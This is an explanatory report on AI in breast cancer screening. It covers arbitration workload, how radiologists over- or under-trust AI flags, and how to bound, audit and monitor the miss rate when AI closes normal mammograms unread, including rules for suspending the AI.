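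Load is the share of the team's capacity that the work uses. Variability is the variance of the time per case divided by the square of the average time per case.

In their main example, a task takes people an average of 60 minutes without AI, with a variability of 0.10. With AI, the average falls to 51 minutes but the variability rises to 1.25, because most tasks need only a short check and a few come back with errors that take a long time to fix. If 0.6 tasks arrive per hour, the average wait rises from about 50 minutes to 60, even though people spend less time per task on average. If 0.9 arrive per hour, the team without AI is close to overload, and AI cuts the average wait from about five hours to three.

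Arbitration creates a pattern similar to the one Bartolucci and Vivo studied, since most cases need no human time after the first read and a few need several people, often the most senior. They did not study screening, where images tend to arrive in batches from each clinic. In GEMINI, the panel came from a pool of only five readers. In the NHS simulation of AI as second reader, arbitration reads rose by 60%. A programme should therefore set a separate capacity limit for arbitrators, or shortening the reading queue may lengthen the arbitration queue.

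An overloaded service can also use the model to work out what share of its cases needs AI. Suppose reading takes 110 hours a week and staff have 100. If AI cuts the human time per case by 20%, after counting any extra reviews, at least 45% of cases have to go through the AI workflow to stop the backlog growing.

Bartolucci and Vivo also work out when a reviewer with limited time should check an AI result at all. The answer closely resembles the break-even formula for reads. A check is worthwhile if the risk of an error exceeds

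cost of the reviewer's time ÷ (effectiveness of the check × loss from an error).

As the queue grows, each minute of checking delays more people, so the reviewer lets riskier cases through unchecked. In one example, risky cases become more common, which lengthens the queue, and the threshold for checking rises from an 11% risk of error to 33%. Reviewers then check less when errors are most frequent.

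A screening programme that adjusted its rule-out threshold to suit its backlog would behave the same way. A fixed minimum sensitivity prevents this, but the queue will keep growing until the programme finds more readers or invites fewer people.

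## How do readers behave once AI changes what they see?

Most estimates of savings and detection rates for AI workflows come from simulations that reuse readers' past decisions. But a new routing rule changes which cases reach a radiologist, what information comes with them and how much cancer the radiologist expects to find.

Reader behaviour matters more for some views than for others. The case for having a human read every image suffers most if readers rely on the software, because it assumes they will catch what AI misses. Rule-out works only if people read the remaining cases at least as well as they used to read the full mix. Learned deferral is trained on readers' past decisions, so even a rule that accounts for fatigue will be wrong if using it changes how they decide. Letting AI issue the first result for everyone depends least on readers, although some services have them check the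 positives.

### An experiment with real arbitrators

Arbitration is hard to simulate because no record shows how an arbitrator would have treated a flag that only AI raised. For *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), Warren, Venton and colleagues therefore had people arbitrate. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and excluded 4,398, nearly all because Google's AI could not process the images. They prepared two versions of every remaining case, one with the original two readers' opinions and one with AI's in place of the second reader's.

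A pair of readers made a new decision on each case that needed arbitration under the centre's own rule. The 22 readers, only one of whom had used AI before, completed 8,732 arbitrations across the two versions. Each pair looked at the woman's current images and any earlier ones, then at the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the AI's boxes around suspicious areas. People may decide differently when no patient's care depends on the answer, but this would affect both versions.

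Follow-up lasted 39 months and included the next screening round. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5% respectively. AI as second reader was non-inferior within the chosen margin of five percentage points. CoDoC's developers used the same loose margin, but these results were well inside it. The 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from −0.7 to 3.2 points, and a loss of 0.7 points would mean detecting about five fewer of the 723 cancers.

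The effect on arbitration depended heavily on each centre's rule:

| | Centre that arbitrates disagreements only | Centre that arbitrates every proposed recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations with two human readers | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations with AI as second reader | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| Increase | 142% | 22% |

One centre sent every proposed recall to arbitration. It was already arbitrating 11.3% of cases before it introduced AI, and many of the women the AI flagged would have gone to arbitration anyway. At the other centre, the two human readers had disagreed on only 3.9% of cases, so most AI flags created a new disagreement.

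Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40% if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary reads, a ratio from a British study published in 2005. But that 40% is a share of the time spent on initial reads alone. Their counts imply a reduction of 34% when the total includes arbitration, and about 31% if each woman whose images the AI could not process gets two human reads.

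### Cancers that the arbitrators overruled

Before arbitration, the version with AI looked much better at finding cancer early. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of women:

| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Two readers: flagged | Two readers: recalled after arbitration | Reader and AI: flagged | Reader and AI: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
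| Between screenings | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

The reader and AI together had flagged 124 of the cancers that were diagnosed later, 73 more than the two human readers, but after arbitration the difference was ten.

The arbitrators had reason to doubt the AI's flags, since more than nine in ten of the women whose cases they saw were healthy. They cleared 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women whom the AI had flagged, but they also overruled 93 of its correct flags, 80 of them on cancers that surfaced later. Experts had marked the site of the cancer in 84 of these 93 cases. The AI had boxed a cancer in 48 of those 84, but in the other 36 it had boxed only the wrong place, which gave the arbitrators little reason to agree with it.

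Earlier mammograms were probably a factor too. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI version. The AI does not use earlier images, and a reader who sees that a shadow has not changed in three years may reasonably dismiss it. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards, 12 thought the AI was unreliable for women with earlier images, and 15 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

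Warren and colleagues suggest showing arbitrators how confident the AI is in each box, and building earlier images into the software. They also raise the possibility of recalling women with very high scores without arbitration. That would catch some of the cancers missed at arbitration, but it would break a policy of "no recall without human agreement".

### Five pathways in Victoria

Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction for population mammographic screening*, approached the problem from the other side. They kept the simulation but added a model of how AI sways people. Their data were 149,105 screenings from Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. With no influence on readers, four of their five pathways compared with current practice as follows:

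| Pathway | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 79.8% | 96.0% | – |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | None |
| AI as second reader | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% |
| AI decides the highest and lowest scores, and people read the rest as usual | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% |
| AI sends 90% of cases to one reader and the rest to two | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% |

As a second reader, AI found 33 more cancers and caused 354 fewer false recalls. As a filter for the cases it was confident about, it found 25 more cancers and avoided 779 false recalls. In the third pathway, a single radiologist could see the AI's result.

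Frazer and colleagues then let the simulated readers change their minds. Whenever a reader disagreed with the AI, the reader switched to its answer with a probability s, which ran from 0 to 50%. In a helpful version, readers switched only when the AI was right. In a harmful version, they switched only when it was wrong. In a neutral version, they switched regardless, which is how the researchers modelled automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. For the neutral version, the result on any group of cases is a weighted average:

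reader's new sensitivity = (1 − s) × reader's own sensitivity + s × AI's sensitivity.

Automation bias helps a reader who is worse than the AI and harms one who is better. The average radiologist in Victoria caught 66.3% of cancers, so deferring to an AI that catches 75.0% was an improvement. A third reader catches 97.5% of the cancers that reach arbitration, and tends to miss some by deferring to the AI. If everyone always followed the AI, every decision left to people would match the AI's, which would be better than using one reader but worse than using two readers with arbitration.

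The pathways also differ in how many people the AI can influence. When it replaces the second reader, only the arbitrator sees its result. Arbitrators could defer to the AI on roughly 30% of disagreements before sensitivity dropped below current practice. When AI decides who gets one reader and who gets two, everyone sees its result. Sensitivity then ranged from 3.4 percentage points above current practice, if readers took half of the AI's good advice and none of the bad, to 6.7 points below, if they took half of the bad and none of the good. MASAI, the Swedish trial, used a similar design and found more cancers than double reading, which suggests that its radiologists took more good advice than bad.

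Frazer and colleagues modelled only readers who move towards the AI, but the London arbitrators often moved away from it. A third reader's past record comes from disputes in which at least one person had seen something suspicious, so it may be a poor guide to disputes where only the AI flagged something. Detecting the extra 33 cancers probably depends on arbitrators treating an AI flag as they would a colleague's.

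### Trust in a clean image, distrust of a flag

Experiments have found that readers can trust AI too much or too little. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced NHS readers read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with AI marks. The researchers chose many cases that the AI got wrong. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the marks to 39% with them. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze also settled on fewer points per second.

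The AI's false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. For 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, and two did so with it.

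Both changes amount to fewer recalls. Everyone read without AI first, and there was no second round without AI for comparison, so the same pattern could have appeared if readers had become more reluctant to recall by the second round. The test was also designed so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The 32-point fall applies to the cancers that AI misses and is a poor guide to a whole programme's sensitivity.

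A study in Milan found that readers followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a French experiment by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), four radiologists received the marks of a first reader, which was sometimes AI and sometimes a colleague. Their odds of correcting a first reader's mistake were about twice as high when the mistake was the AI's. Telling the radiologists whether they were checking a person or software raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

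Despite this scrutiny, final accuracy was lower after an AI first read (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%). The AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists, and the second readers dismissed correct AI marks on cancers 13 times.

These results could be explained by readers looking for reasons to reject a mark but having no similar prompt to question an unmarked image. If so, they would be better at removing the AI's false alarms than at finding the cancers it misses, which is a problem for programmes that keep a human reader mainly to catch missed cancers. Lowering the AI's threshold for marking would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but checking marks takes time. In the NHS experiment, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

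### AI advice before or after the reader's own judgement

A programme could also hide the AI's result until the reader has recorded an opinion. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's answers from the start. The other gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

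Radiologists who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their provisional answers, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and found it less useful. The extra step did not lengthen the task. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its answers from the start did only slightly better because they also accepted its mistakes.

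Asking readers for their own opinion before showing them the AI's protects them from bad advice, but it also means they lose some good advice. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an opinion piece by the breast radiologist Pesapane, recommends this order as the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. It makes most sense where the reader's job is to catch what the AI misses. The safety net in PRAIM, the German study, also let radiologists form an opinion first, but they could see the "normal" tags before they opened an image, so only part of the design kept their judgement independent.

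Studies of dog X-rays may not settle when to show AI results to radiologists reading mammograms. In *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologist Jessie Gommers told AuntMinnie that her team was still running reader studies to find the best time.

### More disease in the remaining pile

Removing normal cases makes cancer more common in what is left:

cancer rate in the remaining pile = overall rate × share of cancers kept ÷ share of cases kept.

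In the million stored Norwegian examinations, closing the lowest-scoring 70% would keep 98% of the cancers that double reading found and raise their rate among the remaining examinations from 0.6% to 1.9%. Closing half of the cases can at most double the rate, as the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe points out in an editorial described by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*. Sorting cases into separate piles changes the rate much more. In MASAI's interim analysis, screening found cancer in 7.2% of the women with a score of 10 and 0.02% of those with scores of 1 to 7.

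People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists are susceptible too and that the effect has proved hard to reduce.

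One explanation for missing rare targets is a criterion shift, in which people demand stronger evidence before they report something they rarely see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) examines such shifts in a meta-analysis. Another explanation is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 members of the public searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. The paper attributes most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

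A second reader may not correct the first reader's bias if both expect little disease. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined the answers of people who had sorted sets of images in which targets were either common or rare, and found that the individuals' bias carried over to the combined answer.

It is partly sensible for readers to shift their criterion with the cancer rate in the pile. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. If 0.6% of women in the pile have cancer, a woman with this shadow has about a 6% chance of having it. If 1.9% have cancer, her chance is about 16%, and if 0.02% do, it is about 0.2%. A reader who recalls a woman with this shadow in one pile and clears a woman with the same shadow in another may be right both times. But if the AI's low score already reflects how faint the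 shadow is, a reader who discounts the shadow again because of the score counts the same evidence twice.

Rule-out therefore probably leads to more recalls and fewer misses among the cases that people still read. The Spanish trial is partly consistent with this, because detection and recalls both rose after AI removed the low-risk cases, and recalls failed their non-inferiority test, according to France's Institut national du cancer (2026). But the readers also had AI support, and a higher cancer rate alone cannot explain why neither figure changed much with tomosynthesis, where AI removed a similar share of cases. The laboratory experiments can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, because they compare much larger differences in cancer rate than a rise from 0.6% to 1.9%.

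The prevalence effect is a more direct problem for policies that keep one human read of low-scoring cases, because the reader knows that almost none of them are cancer. MASAI's radiologists found very few cancers among women with scores of 1 to 7. This could be because there were few to find or because the radiologists' attention lapsed. Follow-up is somewhat reassuring, since the AI group as a whole did not have more interval cancers than the control group.

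### Loss of skill

All the experiments above measured what people do while AI is advising them or soon after they first encounter it. None tested how readers perform without AI after months of using it routinely, so they provide no evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

The closest measurement is of how readers search images. Hall describes an experiment by Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds on the lesion instead of 4.4. The accuracy of their recall decisions did not change significantly. Readers might miss more if they kept to the narrower search when the software was down, but this is conjecture.

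Practice would certainly change. The readers in the London experiment read an average of 6,000 examinations a year. At England's detection rate, and with the same staff sharing whatever AI leaves, the effect on one reader would be roughly this:

| | Examinations a year | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 6,000 | 54 |
| AI replaces the second reader | 3,000 | 27 |
| AI closes the lowest-scoring half | 3,000 | Nearly 54 |

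Readers see fewer cancers when AI replaces the second reader, and fewer normal images when AI is used for rule-out. No study here shows which loss of practice matters more, or whether seeing cancer more often might improve a reader's skill. Both arrangements would take this reader below England's minimum of 4,000 examinations a year, so a programme would have to divide the reading among fewer people or change the minimum. Trainees are the greater worry because they have no earlier habits to fall back on. In an editorial on the NHS eye-tracking experiment, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna calls for particular care in preparing them.

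### What a programme has to measure live

Pesapane recalls that American screening services widely adopted an older generation of computer-aided detection, but that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to show the expected benefit.

The most useful record includes both the reader's opinion before seeing the AI's result and the final decision. Comparing the two shows how often AI changes a reader's mind and, once follow-up is complete, whether the change was right. Where readers see the AI's result from the start, the programme can make a similar comparison by withholding it from a random sample of cases. The same sample would show whether people still read well without AI.

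Recalls and detections need to be counted separately for each band of AI scores, because a rise in one band can hide a fall in another. The NHS trial EDITH randomly assigns clinics to a workflow each day, so it can compare recall habits within the same centre. But if the same readers work under all three workflows, habits from one may carry over to another, and the trial would then understate the difference between workflows.

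The programme should time arbitration separately, because the five-to-one ratio is an assumption and different staff may do the work. GEMINI could report how long its additional reads took only because that part of the study ran live. The programme should also track every woman whom only the AI flagged and the arbitrators cleared. In the London experiment, the AI was wrongly overruled on about two cancers per 1,000 women, and most of these took up to three years to surface. These checks have to continue after launch, because readers who have seen the AI succeed and fail for a year may trust it differently from the 22 in London, nearly all of whom were new to it. If arbitrators clear almost every woman whom only the AI flagged, the programme is paying for arbitration that changes very few decisions. Following up those women will show whether to raise the AI's threshold or retrain the arbitrators.

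## Can the safety of unread cases be shown in advance?

A programme needs strong evidence before it lets AI close cases unread, because it may not find out for years that AI is closing the wrong ones, whereas it would notice a badly set arbitration threshold within weeks. That evidence is hard to get because cancers are rare among the lowest-scoring cases, so a programme needs a great many cases to show that they are rare enough.

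### How many cases it takes

If a programme checks n closed cases and finds no cancer in any of them, the true miss rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%. That value is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that AI misses cancer in fewer than 1 in 10,000 closed cases, the programme needs to check about 30,000 of them and find no misses.

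A safe system can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a miss.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the idea to any number of misses. With k misses in n cases, the 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time. Each miss adds to the number of cases the programme needs:

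| Misses found | 95% upper bound | Closed cases needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 170,000 |

The formula assumes that cases are independent, so it has to count people rather than images. A mammogram usually consists of four images of the same woman, taken on the same machine within minutes of each other. If 7,500 women had no missed cancers, the correct bound is 1 in 2,500, but counting their 30,000 images would give 1 in 10,000.

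### A model trained to close cases

Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, used the Clopper–Pearson bound to assess a model they had trained specifically for rule-out. Ordinary training rewards a model for separating cancers from normal images in general. Theirs adds a penalty when a cancer scores too close to the closing threshold, or below it:

penalty = average of max(0, threshold + 0.10 − score) over the cancer images.

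At the start of each of 20 training rounds, the researchers recalculated the threshold on a tenth of the data that they had set aside. They chose the highest threshold at which the 95% upper bound on the share of cancer images among those closed was no more than 1%. This calculation counted images and was used only to guide training. For the final results, they counted cases, and closed a case only if all its images scored below the threshold.

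The model was tested on 5,997 screening cases from Newfoundland and Labrador, of which 149 had cancer. A fifth of the cases were used to set the final threshold, and the results come from the other 4,797, which included 119 cancers. With a sensitivity target of 98%, the model closed 19.74% of these cases, and the 99% upper bound on the cancer rate among the closed cases was 0.70%. A version with a fixed threshold during training closed 15.45%, and a model with ordinary training did not reach the target.

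A bound of 0.70% is not very reassuring, given that routine reading found cancer in 0.97% of all the women in GEMINI, the Aberdeen study by de Vries and colleagues. However, the bound comes from the Canadian cases, about 2.5% of which had cancer, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If the model separated cases equally well in Aberdeen, the bound there would be roughly 0.27%, or 1 in 365.

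The bound is high mainly because the model closed only 947 cases in the test. It corresponds to one missed cancer, but would have been at least 0.49% even with none. The fifth of the data used to set the threshold contained only 30 cancers, so meeting the 98% target meant keeping all of them, and the lowest-scoring one determined the threshold.

The results also combine five models, each trained on a different part of the data, whereas a programme would install one. The model was weak, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.72, while commercial products often exceed 0.9. The study is therefore better evidence for the training method than for this model. On a second dataset, from the United States and Australia, the new method closed 14.31% of cases and ordinary training closed 7.04%. The new method did this with a slightly lower area under the curve, so a programme can't tell from overall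 accuracy how many cases a model can safely close.

### Misses that a reader would have caught

Some of the cancers that AI closes would have been missed anyway. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, therefore define two rates:

- The gross false omission rate is the share of closed cases that have cancer.
- The net false omission rate is the share of closed cases that have a cancer the radiologist would have found.

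They applied an open-source model called Mirai to 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre, where 864 women had a cancer diagnosis within a year. They compared two thresholds on its scale from 0 to 1:

| | Close scores up to 0.05 | Close scores up to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
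| Cancers among them that radiologists had found | 30 | 141 |
| Net false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Cancers that radiologists had missed among the remaining cases | 129 | 66 |

The last row matters because radiologists may read better when they have fewer cases and more of them contain cancer. Bernstein and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had missed among the remaining cases. At the lower threshold, that is about 39 cancers, which more than makes up for the 30 lost. At the higher threshold, it is only 20, which leaves a net loss of 121. Even finding all 66 missed cancers would not make up for the 141 lost. The 30% is hypothetical, and a programme would have to measure the real figure with its own readers.

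Closing cases also avoids false alarms. The lower threshold would have avoided about 82 recalls for each cancer missed, and the higher one 42. Fan and colleagues' figure for the United States implies that a programme should require at least 163 avoided recalls per missed cancer. Bernstein and colleagues object that such trade-off ratios are hard to define and justify.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 makes sense only for the net rate. Most interval cancers cannot be seen on the earlier mammogram, so a gross limit would count cancers against the AI that no reader could have found.

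The best evidence on the net rate comes from PRAIM, the German study. Radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 7,700 of the cases that the AI had tagged as normal, with a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 5,300. But they could see the tag first, which may have led them to miss some cancers.

### Thresholds that come with a guarantee

A programme can also decide first how much error it will accept, then calculate the threshold from that. One method, conformal risk control, uses a set of past cases with known answers, called the calibration set. It picks the highest threshold that satisfies

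(errors in the calibration set + 1) ÷ (cases in the calibration set + 1) ≤ acceptable error rate.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case will be an error.

*RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to retinal photographs. The system checks each photograph for 24 diseases, then either accepts its own result or refers the photograph to an ophthalmologist. An accepted result counted as unsafe if it was wrong about whether the eye was normal or missed any disease. With 384 calibration photographs and a limit of 5%, the formula allows at most 18 unsafe results. In a test on 640 new photographs, the system accepted its result for 37.7%, and 5.5% of all 640 had an accepted result that was unsafe.

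The 5% in this guarantee is a share of all photographs, not just the accepted ones. Among accepted results, about one in seven was unsafe (5.5% divided by 37.7%). A screening programme using the method would need to work out the unsafe rate among closed cases separately.

The guarantee also holds only on average. When Sulman and colleagues repeated the calibration on random splits of the data, the unsafe rate averaged 4.9%, but it exceeded about 6.9% in a tenth of the splits. A guarantee about the average requires less data than a stricter one, but for a limit of 1 missed cancer per 10,000 women screened, the formula still requires at least 9,999 calibration cases.

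Mukherjee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *OraRefer*, offer a stricter guarantee, this one about sensitivity. Their system screens for mouth cancer and the abnormalities that can precede it by combining all of a patient's smartphone photographs into one score. They point out that two earlier studies split the same data by photograph, so a patient could appear in both the training and the test data.

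The threshold is chosen from the scores of calibration patients known to have disease. It is the highest of these scores that still gives 95% confidence that at least 90% of future patients with disease will score at or above it. This takes at least 29 patients with disease. With 28, the chance that all of them come from the higher-scoring 90% is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%. That is above the 5% allowed, so even the lowest score can't be used as the threshold.

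In a test on 714 patients, the system caught 95% of those with disease, above the 90% target, but its specificity was only 61%. A less strict threshold, set to meet the target only on average, caught 90.6% with a specificity of 79.3%. The stricter guarantee meant about 60 more unnecessary referrals among the 333 patients without disease.

The system missed three of the 61 patients with cancer. The guarantee covers cancer and its precursors together. Each calibration set contained only 8 to 12 patients with cancer, too few for a separate cancer guarantee. A breast programme that wanted 95% confidence in a sensitivity of 99% would need data on at least 299 cancers, or about 33,000 screenings at England's detection rate.

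### New scanners and new software

All these methods assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that the order of the cases carries no information, so nobody could tell old cases from new ones by their data. When Sulman and colleagues tested their system on photographs from another population and other cameras, it referred 87.4% of them. More than half of the results it accepted were still unsafe, which amounts to 6.8% of all the photographs. Unreliable labels in the new dataset explain part of this.

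A new scanner can cause the same problem within one programme. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a commercial product on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine:

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged with one shared threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity with one shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
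| Sensitivity with a threshold for each machine | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

The overall sensitivity with the shared threshold was 83.8%, which does not show the failure on the Philips machines. Lowering their threshold only partly solved the problem, because the AI was worse at separating cancers from normal images on those machines. The product's developer had trained it mostly on images from other makes. The Philips images included only 35 cancers, so the exact sensitivity on those machines is uncertain, but Blum and colleagues conclude that some machines may have to be used without AI.

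Changes to X-ray machines that nobody notices can also affect the AI's results. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 British machines and found up to seven software versions in use on a single model. It cites a study in which an upgrade made images sharper by a barely visible amount, and the AI then recalled about four times as many cases. The GEMINI team froze changes to the X-ray machines but had no time for the recalibration that the AI vendor recommended.

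The AI itself also changes. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. These are the results for cases that scored 1 to 7 out of 10:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80,136 | 80,483 |
| Cancers that readers had found | 32 | 10 |
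| Interval cancers | 61 | 67 |

If a programme had closed these cases, the upgrade would have cut the net loss by two-thirds but barely changed the gross rate. Under the new version, however, eleven cancers that readers had found dropped from the top score to a lower one, and both radiologists had considered three of them at least moderately suspicious. A bound calculated for the old version is not guaranteed to hold for the new one, so the programme has to rerun the test on stored images before it upgrades.

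### Small groups and unconfirmed disease

A small group can have a higher miss rate even when a bound holds for the whole population. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI's sensitivity for women of mixed ethnicity was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, but the 95% interval ran from 16 points below to no difference. These women made up about 1% of the study. To get 30,000 closed cases from a group that size, a programme would have to close about three million in total. If AI closed half of England's screenings, reaching that total would take almost three years.

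The AI's sensitivity, like that of the readers in the same study, depended on how long the researchers followed the women. It was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at that screening, and 54.1% with 39 months of follow-up. A review of seven studies, *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, likewise found that results at the same threshold varied with the software version and the completeness of follow-up.

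Missed cancers become harder to count once AI closes cases unread. The programme doesn't recall these women for further tests, so it finds none of their cancers at that screening. It would then have no record of missed cancers among the closed cases until symptoms appeared or the women came back for their next screening. To know its current miss rate, the programme has to keep having people read some of these cases.

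### Auditing closed cases

A random audit sends some closed cases to a reader. The programme should mix these cases into the ordinary reading list so that the reader doesn't know which they are, because people look less carefully when they expect to find nothing.

The number of audits a programme needs depends on how rare missed cancers are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled miss rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs enough audits to find about nine missed cancers at the usual rate. The programme raises the alarm if it finds 15 or more. If the rate has doubled, it should find about 18.

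| Usual rate of cancers that a reader would find | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 600 (Bernstein and colleagues, higher threshold) | 5,500 |
| 1 in 1,370 (Bernstein and colleagues, lower threshold) | 12,500 |
| 1 in 7,700 (PRAIM's normal tag) | 70,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91,000 |

The safer an AI is to begin with, the more audits are needed to detect that it has become less safe. The workload is manageable for a national programme. If AI closed half of England's 2.15 million annual screenings, 70,500 audits would cover about one closed case in 15 and take about 800 hours a year at 41 seconds each, the Norwegian average. But a single service that closed 20,000 cases a year would have to read all of them for three and a half years. Larger failures can be detected with far fewer audits. About 2,400 audits, with an alarm at two cancers, would be enough to detect a tenfold rise in the PRAIM rate.

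The programme can also audit some cases more often than others. When Larsen and colleagues ran the new version of Transpara, cancer was found, at that screening or within two years, about three times as often in cases that scored 7 as in those that scored 1 to 5. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that varies the chance of an audit and weights each error to compensate, so an error in a case with a 1-in-20 chance of an audit counts as 20 errors. The method is meant to keep unaudited errors below a set rate even when errors are rare. But in screening, an audit finds only the cancers that the reader can see.

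Managers will want to look at the results before the year ends. Separate monthly tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have a 46% chance of raising at least one in a year. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) discusses tests that control false alarms however often someone looks, including some for results that arrive late.

### Faster and slower warnings

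A service can spot some failures without waiting for any diagnosis. If it replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one in the Swiss programme, it would expect about 23 flags in the first 100 examinations and get about five, a gap far too large to be chance. An alarm on the number of flags should respond to changes in either direction. A sudden rise annoys readers and gets attention, but a fall looks like good news even though it may mean that AI is closing cases with cancer.

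Low risk scores can be a sign of bad images. When Sulman and colleagues severely blurred their photographs, the share of unsafe results rose to 72%, but the system's average estimate of its own risk fell from 0.36 to 0.13. A separate image-quality check, which rejected poor photographs before the AI diagnosed them, roughly halved the worst rate of accepted errors.

Score alarms also go off when nothing is wrong. In the London services that tested Google's AI, recall rates varied a lot from week to week for both people and AI, so each site needs alarm limits based on its own history. The programme can add a direct test after each change to a machine. De Vries and colleagues suggest using realistic breast phantoms, which are artificial breasts with known contents.

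Counting interval cancers is a slower check, but it covers every closed case and needs no extra reads. However, the total is not a sensitive measure. In the Norwegian data for the new version of Transpara, low-scoring cases included 67 interval cancers and 10 cancers that readers had found. If closing these cases turned all 10 into interval cancers, the total would rise by only 15%, which could easily be due to chance. Reviewers should therefore re-examine the earlier images and separately count the cancers that most readers would have caught.

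### When to stop

In September 2026, the German company Vara announced the first European certification for AI that closes normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. Its monitoring system, ATMON, tracks each site's threshold, X-ray hardware, daily performance, detection rate and recall rate. If these move outside set limits, for which Vara's announcement gives no figures, the site returns to full human reading. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, the main study behind the certification, tested AI as a support for double reading, not on its own.

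The detection rate alone would not reveal a moderate rise in misses. If the miss rate among PRAIM's tagged cases doubled, detection would fall by less than 0.1 per 1,000 women, from 6.7. A suspension rule needs several signals:

| Signal | Available after | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and software version, recorded in each image file | Seconds | Any version not yet tested with the AI | People read that machine's cases |
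| Share of cases that AI closes on each machine | Days | Outside the machine's usual range | People read its new cases, and those closed since the last normal week |
| Cancers found by audit | Months | 15 in 70,500 audits, or two in any 2,400 chosen in advance | All sites return to human reading |
| Interval cancers that most readers would have caught | Up to three years | Clearly above the rate under human reading | The programme closes fewer cases or withdraws the AI |

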